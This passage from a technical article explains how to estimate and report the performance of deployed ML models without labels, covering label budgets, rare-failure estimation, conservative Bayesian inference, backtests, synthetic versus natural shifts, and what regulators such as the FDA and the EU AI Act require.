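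After a harmless but lasting shift, the monitor can request nearly every label, because the 1% budget applies only while inputs look as they did before. Someone has to decide in advance what happens if the money for labels runs out. Changes that don't affect the inputs, such as new diagnostic criteria, would not trigger extra labelling, so Cao proposes spending part of the budget on a second labelling schedule that doesn't depend on the inputs.

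### Label budgets for choosing between models

After finding a decline, an operator may have to choose between the current model, an older version and a repaired one. A single label tests all of them on the same case, but it does not change their ranking if they all gave the same answer. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) builds a labelling method called PORTAL on this fact. It selects cases for labelling where the candidates disagree and another candidate could still overtake the leading one. It stops when the remaining budget cannot change the choice or the possible gain is too small to justify another label.

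In a test on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, PORTAL reached 79.3% accuracy using 612 labels, while a rival method that also selected cases for labelling reached 79.2% using 7,065. PORTAL therefore used 91% fewer labels, and it used 95% fewer on the harder CIFAR-100 photographs. However, always using one of the candidates needed no labels and was slightly more accurate on both collections. Labels helped more when pictures arrived grouped by subject. The same kind of candidate then fell to 22.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model and 51.3% for PORTAL.

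More labels do not help if the way of choosing them favours the wrong model. Write $\Delta$ for the better model's true advantage, $\beta$ for the bias that the choice of cases adds, and $\sigma$ for the typical variation per case. After $m$ labels, the chance of choosing the worse model is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\Delta+\beta)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the advantage is two percentage points, the bias is minus three and the variation is 50. With 100 labels, the operator chooses the worse model 58% of the time. With 10,000, this rises to 98%.

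Proving which model is best takes many more labels than making a good guess. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) examined how many labels would settle the choice whatever the remaining labels turned out to be, using 108 comparisons between models that can decline to answer when unsure. Labelling 10% of the cases was too little in all 108 comparisons, and 20% was too little in 96. Labels on cases where the models agreed could also affect the choice, because two models can give the same answer but differ in whether they are confident enough to use it. Accepting any model within half a percentage point of the best hardly helped when few cases were labelled, since 20% was still too little in 86 comparisons.

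### Estimating failures too rare for an audit

Developers who can alter a model may be able to make a rare failure common, measure its rate in the altered model, and use that to calculate the rate in the original. Reichherzer and colleagues do this for failures that safety fine-tuning has made rare. Their main example is a language model that they trained to write code that always takes the same time to compare passwords and similar secrets. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand outputs typically contain no failures.

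The method compares the word probabilities of the models before and after fine-tuning, and moves them in the opposite direction until failures are frequent. In one run, 124 of 1,024 outputs then failed, or 12%. The failed outputs' probabilities also show how fast the failure rate changes with each step in that direction. This run was 5.5 steps away from the fine-tuned model. If the rate falls fivefold with each step back, the estimate for the fine-tuned model is

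$$\frac{12.1\%}{5^{5.5}} \approx 0.0017\%,$$

or about 1 in 58,000. The fivefold fall is an invented figure, but it shows how sensitive the result is. A fourfold fall would give an estimate more than three times as high.

With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, the method estimated rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. This is accurate enough to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but not to check a tight threshold. The method needs the full word probabilities of both models, so an outside auditor usually cannot use it on a closed model. It estimates only how often a specified failure occurs for given prompts, so an operator would still need to know how often users send such prompts.

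### Conservative Bayesian inference

For a car's safety monitor, nobody may deliberately make failures common, and the permitted failure rate may be far below 1 in 100,000. In such cases, assessors add other evidence, such as software tests, formal verification or experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with operational data. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution of how plausible each failure rate was beforehand, and updates it as cases come in.

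If the data contain very few failures, the result depends strongly on the prior. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that standard priors meant to express ignorance add unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic. Under the Jeffreys prior, a common choice, about 19,200 failure-free cases are enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, while the rule of three requires 30,000.

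In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only what their evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, rather than a full prior. Zhao and colleagues list other possible statements, including a limit on the expected failure rate or a given level of confidence that the software never fails. Many priors are consistent with such a statement. The assessors use the one that gives the least support to the safety claim and report the resulting confidence in the claim.

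Write $\epsilon$ for the rate that the assessors believe the system achieves, $a$ for their confidence in it, and $b$ for the rate they want to claim. After $n$ failure-free cases, the least favourable prior puts probability $a$ on a rate of exactly $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. Among good systems, one at $\epsilon$ is the least likely to have had no failures so far. Among bad systems, one just above $b$ is the most likely to have been lucky. The remaining confidence is

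$$\frac{a(1-\epsilon)^n}{a(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}.$$

If assessors are already 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, about 8,300 failure-free labelled cases give 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. If they start with only 50% confidence, they need about 32,700 cases. The earlier evidence therefore replaces most of the labels, and the assessors have to be able to defend the 90%.

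Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the method is conservative only in a relative sense, because a prior that is least favourable for one claim, set of data or statistical model need not be so for another. The formula above also assumes that the cases are independent, and in a later paper Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about this. In their example, confidence at first rose with the number of failure-free cases and then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that easy conditions have lasted a long time.

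The results also assume a constant failure rate, so Salako and Muhammad limit them to periods between major software updates or changes in the operating environment. After such a change, assessors cannot simply add new failure-free cases to the old count. They either restart the count or use an extended model that specifies how the old conditions relate to the new ones.

### When a log does not record the type of failure

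The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad is mainly about logs that record a monitor's failures but not whether each was a false alarm or a miss. They give an example log of 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses, to illustrate the data the method needs, but they do not calculate a confidence from it.

The type of each failure matters because it affects the upper limit on the miss rate. Two misses in 50,000 give a 95% upper limit of about 0.013%. If the log records four failures but not their types, anywhere from none to all four could be misses, and the limit is between 0.006% and 0.018%. A careful assessor would use 0.018%. One might expect conservative Bayesian inference to be equally cautious, since it already uses the least favourable prior.

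Salako and Muhammad show that this can be badly wrong. In their scenario, the assessors are 90% confident beforehand that the total failure probability is at most $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ per decision. The monitor completes about $9 \times 10^{11}$ decisions without a failure, which gives them the required 95% confidence in a slightly weaker bound. Their confidence drops when the monitor then fails once, and the table shows how many further failure-free decisions would restore it.

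| What the log records | What the assessors can justify beforehand | Further failure-free decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only that a failure occurred | A minimum for the total failure probability, or one for each type | About $10^{10}$ |
| The type of failure | False alarms and misses each have a probability of at least $10^{-15}$ | About $10^{13}$ |
| The type of failure | Only a minimum for the total failure probability | No number is enough |

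A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making ten such decisions a second, would complete $10^{10}$ decisions in about a day and $10^{13}$ in about three years. An assessor could therefore declare the monitor acceptable again after about a day if the log omitted the failure's type, but would need about three years of evidence if the log included it.

The reason lies in what a sceptic can assume about a good monitor. Suppose the log records only that a failure occurred, not its type. If the sceptic assumes that a good monitor almost never fails, the failure is surprising, but the long run of successes is what a good monitor would produce. Assuming a higher failure rate weakens the evidence from the successes but makes the failure unsurprising. If the log shows that the failure was a miss, the sceptic can assume that good monitors fail at the higher rate but that nearly all their failures are false alarms.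 The miss then counts heavily against the monitor, and the successes count less in its favour. If the sceptic can also assume that a good monitor never misses, a single miss reduces confidence in the monitor to zero.

When no failures have occurred, both kinds of log give the same result. When some have occurred and their types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest. For $k$ failures,

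$$\text{confidence} = \min_{0 \le k_1 \le k}\ C(k_1,\, k-k_1),$$

where $C(k_1, k-k_1)$ is the lowest confidence after $k_1$ false alarms and $k-k_1$ misses. For the four failures in the log of 50,000 decisions, this means five calculations, from no false alarms and four misses to four false alarms and no misses. The result can still be zero if the assessors can justify only a minimum for the total failure probability. In that case, they need evidence about each type of failure, for example from tests of similar monitors.

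## Testing an estimate before relying on it, and reporting it

An operator with old labelled data can run a *backtest* to find out how well a label-free estimator would have worked on that data. The operator picks past months or sites whose correct answers are now known, runs the estimator without those answers, and compares its estimates with the true error rates.

A bank that waits months for fraud reports could test its estimator on last spring's payments, because nearly all the reports for that period have arrived. It should give the estimator only the data that was available at the time, and about as many payments per month as in live use. It should also fix all the settings before comparing the estimates with the reports. If it tries ten versions and keeps the one that fits those months best, that version will probably do worse next year than it did in the test.

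A hospital with a new model has no past months of data on which to test an estimate, but it may have data from other sites. Ulichney and Coston trained a model on intensive-care patients from one hospital and evaluated it for three others. They also ran every method on the original hospital as a control, to show which errors occur even without a shift. The outcomes came from laboratory tests, so they existed only for patients whose clinicians had ordered the test within 12 or 24 hours. A backtest on such data can't measure the true error rate for the other patients. In separate experiments, Ulichney and Coston simulated both the outcomes and the decisions to test, so they knew the outcome for every patient.

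Even with complete labels, the "true" rate in a backtest has some sampling error. If the error rate is $R$ and people have labelled $n$ cases,

$$\text{average squared error in the backtest} \approx \text{estimator's own squared error} + \frac{R(1-R)}{n}.$$

For a rate of 3% and 1,000 cases, the last term alone corresponds to about half a percentage point, so an estimator that appears to be off by that much may be nearly exact.

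### How a low average error can hide a dangerous month

Suppose the operator of the pedestrian detector backtests two estimators over eight months, with enough labels that chance hardly affects the results. The safety limit is 3%, and the error rate on the test set was 1.7%. The table's figures are percentages, except in the last row.

| Month | True error rate | Estimator A | Estimator B | Assuming no change |
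|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| April | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| May | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| June | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| July | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| August | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| September | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| October | 4.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| **Average error** | | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Worst error** | | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| **Breaches missed** | | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

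Estimator A has about half the average error of estimator B, but it put October's error rate at 2.2%, so the operator would have kept the evening service running. B is no more accurate on average than assuming no change, but only B detected October's breach of the limit. B's usual error is also easy to correct, because its estimates were about 0.6 points too high in every month before October. Subtracting that from its October estimate gives 3.4%, still above the limit.

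The operator should therefore report the worst error, the number of missed breaches and the number of false alarms along with the average error. False alarms matter because an estimator that always outputs 10% never misses a breach. Reporting the same figures for a baseline that assumes no change shows whether the estimator does better than that baseline.

Detecting one breach is very little evidence that an estimator will detect others. If it has detected all of $k$ independent past breaches, the 95% upper limit on its chance of missing another of the same kind is $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$. This limit is 95% for one breach and 26% for ten.

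An operator can also check how the estimate's error grows with the size of the shift. Zang and colleagues did this for their radar detectors, measuring the shift as the distance between the mix of answers a detector gave and the mix it should have given. Most errors of their optimal-transport method stayed below ten percentage points as this distance grew. An operator can't calculate that distance without labels, but can measure how far the detector's mix of answers has moved from its mix on the reference data. If it has moved further than in any past month, the backtest provides little evidence of how accurate the current estimate is.

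### Why passing a simulated test is weak evidence

Real breaches are rare, so developers often create artificial ones by blurring images or adding noise. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) explains that such samples are easier to gather than samples that changed naturally. It also cites experiments in which robustness to the usual artificial corruptions was not correlated with robustness to natural ones.

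Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested MOVAL, the estimator for medical images described earlier, by using it to estimate the Dice coefficient both on artificially altered scans and on scans from other scanners or hospitals. The table compares the average error in the two cases, in percentage points.

| Scans | Artificial changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Prostate | 1.7 | 1.6 |
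| Brain lesions | 2.1 | 25.5 |

For the heart and prostate, the artificial changes were a fair guide. For brain lesions, a hospital that had tested only on altered scans would have expected an error of about two points but got one of about 25. It could not have predicted this from the artificial results, because the brain and prostate figures were nearly the same. The average error of 7.7 points given earlier for prostate and brain scans also hides the problem, because it combines the artificial and real results for both.

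The artificial brain scans were altered versions of scans from the original scanner, so they showed the same patients and lesions. The real test used 565 scans from 12 other scanners. The change in scanner was probably also more severe than the artificial changes, since the model's uncorrected confidence was off by 52 points on the scans from other scanners and by 23 points on the altered scans.

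A test on new data from the same hospital is weaker still. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shift*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained chest X-ray classifiers on three large collections and tested estimators on each classifier's own collection and on the other two. Accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the classifier's own collection and about 5 points on the others.

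Simulation is more useful for finding failures. Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of X-rays showing fluid around the lungs, originally 38%, from 5% to 95%. As the share moved away from 38%, every method's estimates became less accurate, especially for measures that depend on how common the disease is. A hospital that sees this in its own tests has to check the disease frequency before it trusts an estimate.

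### Why ranking models is easier than stating an error rate

A hospital choosing between several models may only need to know which one works best on its own patients. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six models for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from a Spanish collection, PadChest, without using its labels. Their method has four steps:

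1. Sort the new X-rays by the model's probability of pneumonia and divide them into, for example, ten groups.
2. For each group, train one small classifier as if nobody in the group had pneumonia, adding labelled pneumonia cases from the old data. Train another as if everyone in the group had it, adding labelled cases without pneumonia.
3. Test both classifiers on other labelled cases from the old data. If nearly everyone in the group is healthy, the first classifier learned from mostly correct labels and does much better. If the group is mixed, the two do about equally well.
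4. Give the model a high score if its groups are mostly of one kind.

Three different collections served in turn as the old data. With a small classifier trained on top of each model, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.94 in all three cases, where 1 is a perfect match. With six models, this means that one neighbouring pair was swapped. Without that training, the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.94.

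Ranking the models by their performance on the old labelled data worked about as well as the new method. With ten groups, the new method ranked them better in two of six comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one. Its advantage was clearer when labels were scarce, and with only 50 labelled cases for testing, it did better on all three collections.

The study covers one disease and one target collection. Larrea and colleagues also selected the new X-rays so that pneumonia was as common as in the old data. They describe this as an experimental control that the method doesn't require, but an operator without labels could not select X-rays this way.

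Ranking models is easier than estimating their error rates, because an error that affects all models alike does not change their order. If three models have error rates of 2%, 4% and 8%, and an estimator gives 1%, 2% and 4%, the ranking is perfect. But with a safety limit of 3%, the operator would wrongly clear the second model. An accurate error rate also requires the estimator to get the scale right under the new conditions, so a correct ranking does not show that even the best model is safe.

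#### Rankings on natural shifts

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten existing estimators rank models, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test collections. The table shows the rank correlation for three of the estimators and how many of the ten exceeded 0.7, the level Yu and colleagues count as effective.

| Test data | Average thresholded confidence | Agreement between models | Optimal transport with a threshold | Estimators above 0.7 |
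|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, artificially corrupted | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, hardest group of patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

A negative correlation means that the estimator tends to rank worse models higher. Choosing a model for the tissue slides by agreement would probably have given a worse result than picking one at random. Ranking models is easier than estimating an error rate, so these failures are a strong reason not to rely on an untested estimator for an error rate.

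The contrast between artificial and natural changes has exceptions. Nine estimators also passed on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, and only two did on a corrupted version of TinyImageNet. The chest X-ray row is an extreme case because its test set contains only women who are ill. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair to the optimal-transport methods, which assume the frequency of each answer changes little.

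They suggest that overconfidence explains many of the failures. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, nearly all the blond people in the training data were women. Models learned that link and confidently labelled blond men as not blond, and none of the ten estimators passed on this dataset.

### Testing with realistic frequencies

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of each class, but blood contains unequal numbers of each type of white blood cell. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 pretrained image models on five of these types. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model with images from one collection, then tested it on three other collections from different microscopes and laboratories.

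They also tried to pick the best of the 15 models without labels. The most promising rule was to choose the model with the highest dispersity, meaning the one whose answers were spread most evenly over the five cell types. The table shows how far the chosen model's F1 score fell short of the best model's on the collection that differed most from the original.

| Mix of cells | Most evenly spread answers | Best score on the original collection |
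|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each type | 0.002 | 0.162 |
| Similar to normal blood, 62% neutrophils | 0.290 | 0.151 |
| 80% neutrophils | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Only 2% lymphocytes | 0.252 | 0.122 |

The rule found a model almost as good as the best when the cell types were present in equal numbers, but with any of the realistic or skewed mixes it did worse than ignoring the new data. Most cells in normal blood are neutrophils, so the rule penalises a model that labels them correctly.

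Adjusting the models without labels had the same weakness. One common method, which re-centres a model's internal features on the average of the new images, helped when the cell types were balanced. In a mix like normal blood, it lowered the F1 score by 0.07 because the average mostly reflects neutrophils. The label-shift correction based on the confusion matrix lowered the score in all 18 combinations of collection and cell mix, because the images had changed as well as the cell mix. An adjustment that gives each predicted cell type equal weight raised the average score in all 18, by 0.06 on average, but still made some individual models worse.

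Sharma and Tapadiva created these mixes by resampling real cells, and an operator can do the same in a backtest. The operator should use images from a real change of site or scanner, and can then vary the frequencies over the range that might occur in use. Reporting only the balanced result would have hidden the failure.

The study also shows why confidence needs checking at each site. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.4 percentage points on the original collection and 35 points on the others. Correcting the confidence with labels from the original collection reduced the gap only to 32 points, while using labels from the new collections reduced it to 7.

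### What a report should contain

A report on a label-free estimate should let readers judge whether the estimate supports the safety claim. It should give the estimate in the same unit as the claim. Białek and colleagues point out that measures of input change usually aren't in units of performance, so a drift score of 0.2 cannot confirm that an error rate is below 3%.

The following invented report continues the backtest of the pedestrian detector, using estimator B in November.

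| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector errs on fewer than 3% of images |
| Estimate | 3.3% in November |
| Range | 2.6% to 3.8%, based on the largest errors in the backtest |
| Assumption | Covariate shift: night images are as difficult as those in the test set |
| Evidence for it | Same camera, software and labelling rules; the new evening routes have street lamps |
| Inputs not covered | 2% of images show thick fog, which the test set lacks |
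| Check with labels | 15 January, using 3,000 random images from November |
| Action until then | Keep the evening service suspended |

The range comes from B's past errors, which went from 0.5 points too low to 0.7 points too high. It is not a confidence interval, because B could make errors that did not occur in those eight months. If another kind of shift is also plausible, the range should include the estimate under that assumption. Leest and colleagues observe that most research on performance estimation relies on strong assumptions about where a change comes from, so a report should state the method's assumption, which the reader most needs to check, as well as its name.

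The foggy images need a separate calculation. If the range applies to the other 98% of images, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2.5%, if the detector makes no mistakes in fog, to 5.7%, if it is always wrong there. The report therefore cannot confirm the claim, even though the low end of the range is below 3%.

Setting the date of the check in advance makes it harder to forget an inconvenient estimate. Once the labels arrive, the operator can add November to the backtest and see whether the true rate was inside the range. Some results should lead to an earlier check. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend manual review or extra labels when estimated performance falls below the acceptable level, when different confidence measures disagree strongly, or when the estimated class frequencies differ greatly from those in the reference data.

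### What authorities ask for

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a *Request For Public Comment* on how others monitor medical devices that use AI. The FDA notes that developers mostly evaluate these devices with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked which performance measures people use, how they balance expert review with automated monitoring, what triggers a closer evaluation and how they respond to a decline in performance. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

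The FDA's request mentions detecting changes in inputs and outputs, which an operator can do without labels. But the FDA states that the request is neither draft nor final guidance, so it does not make a label-free estimate acceptable evidence. The FDA was particularly interested in methods that clinics already use at scale and that have real-world evidence, but most of the evidence for label-free estimators still comes from research datasets.

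Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act goes further by legally requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, under a written monitoring plan, so that they can check whether the system still complies with the Act. It does not prescribe an estimation method. The Act as adopted in 2024 set starting dates of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the version now in force.

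Under UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, a developer could use a label-free estimate as the value of a safety performance indicator, but would have to argue in the safety case that the estimate is accurate enough to reveal a breach. That argument would include a backtest and the breaches the estimate missed in it. The 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes obstacles to monitoring but does not set requirements.

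None of these four documents lists label-free estimates as sufficient evidence that a deployed system is still safe. An operator has to justify each use of such an estimate.
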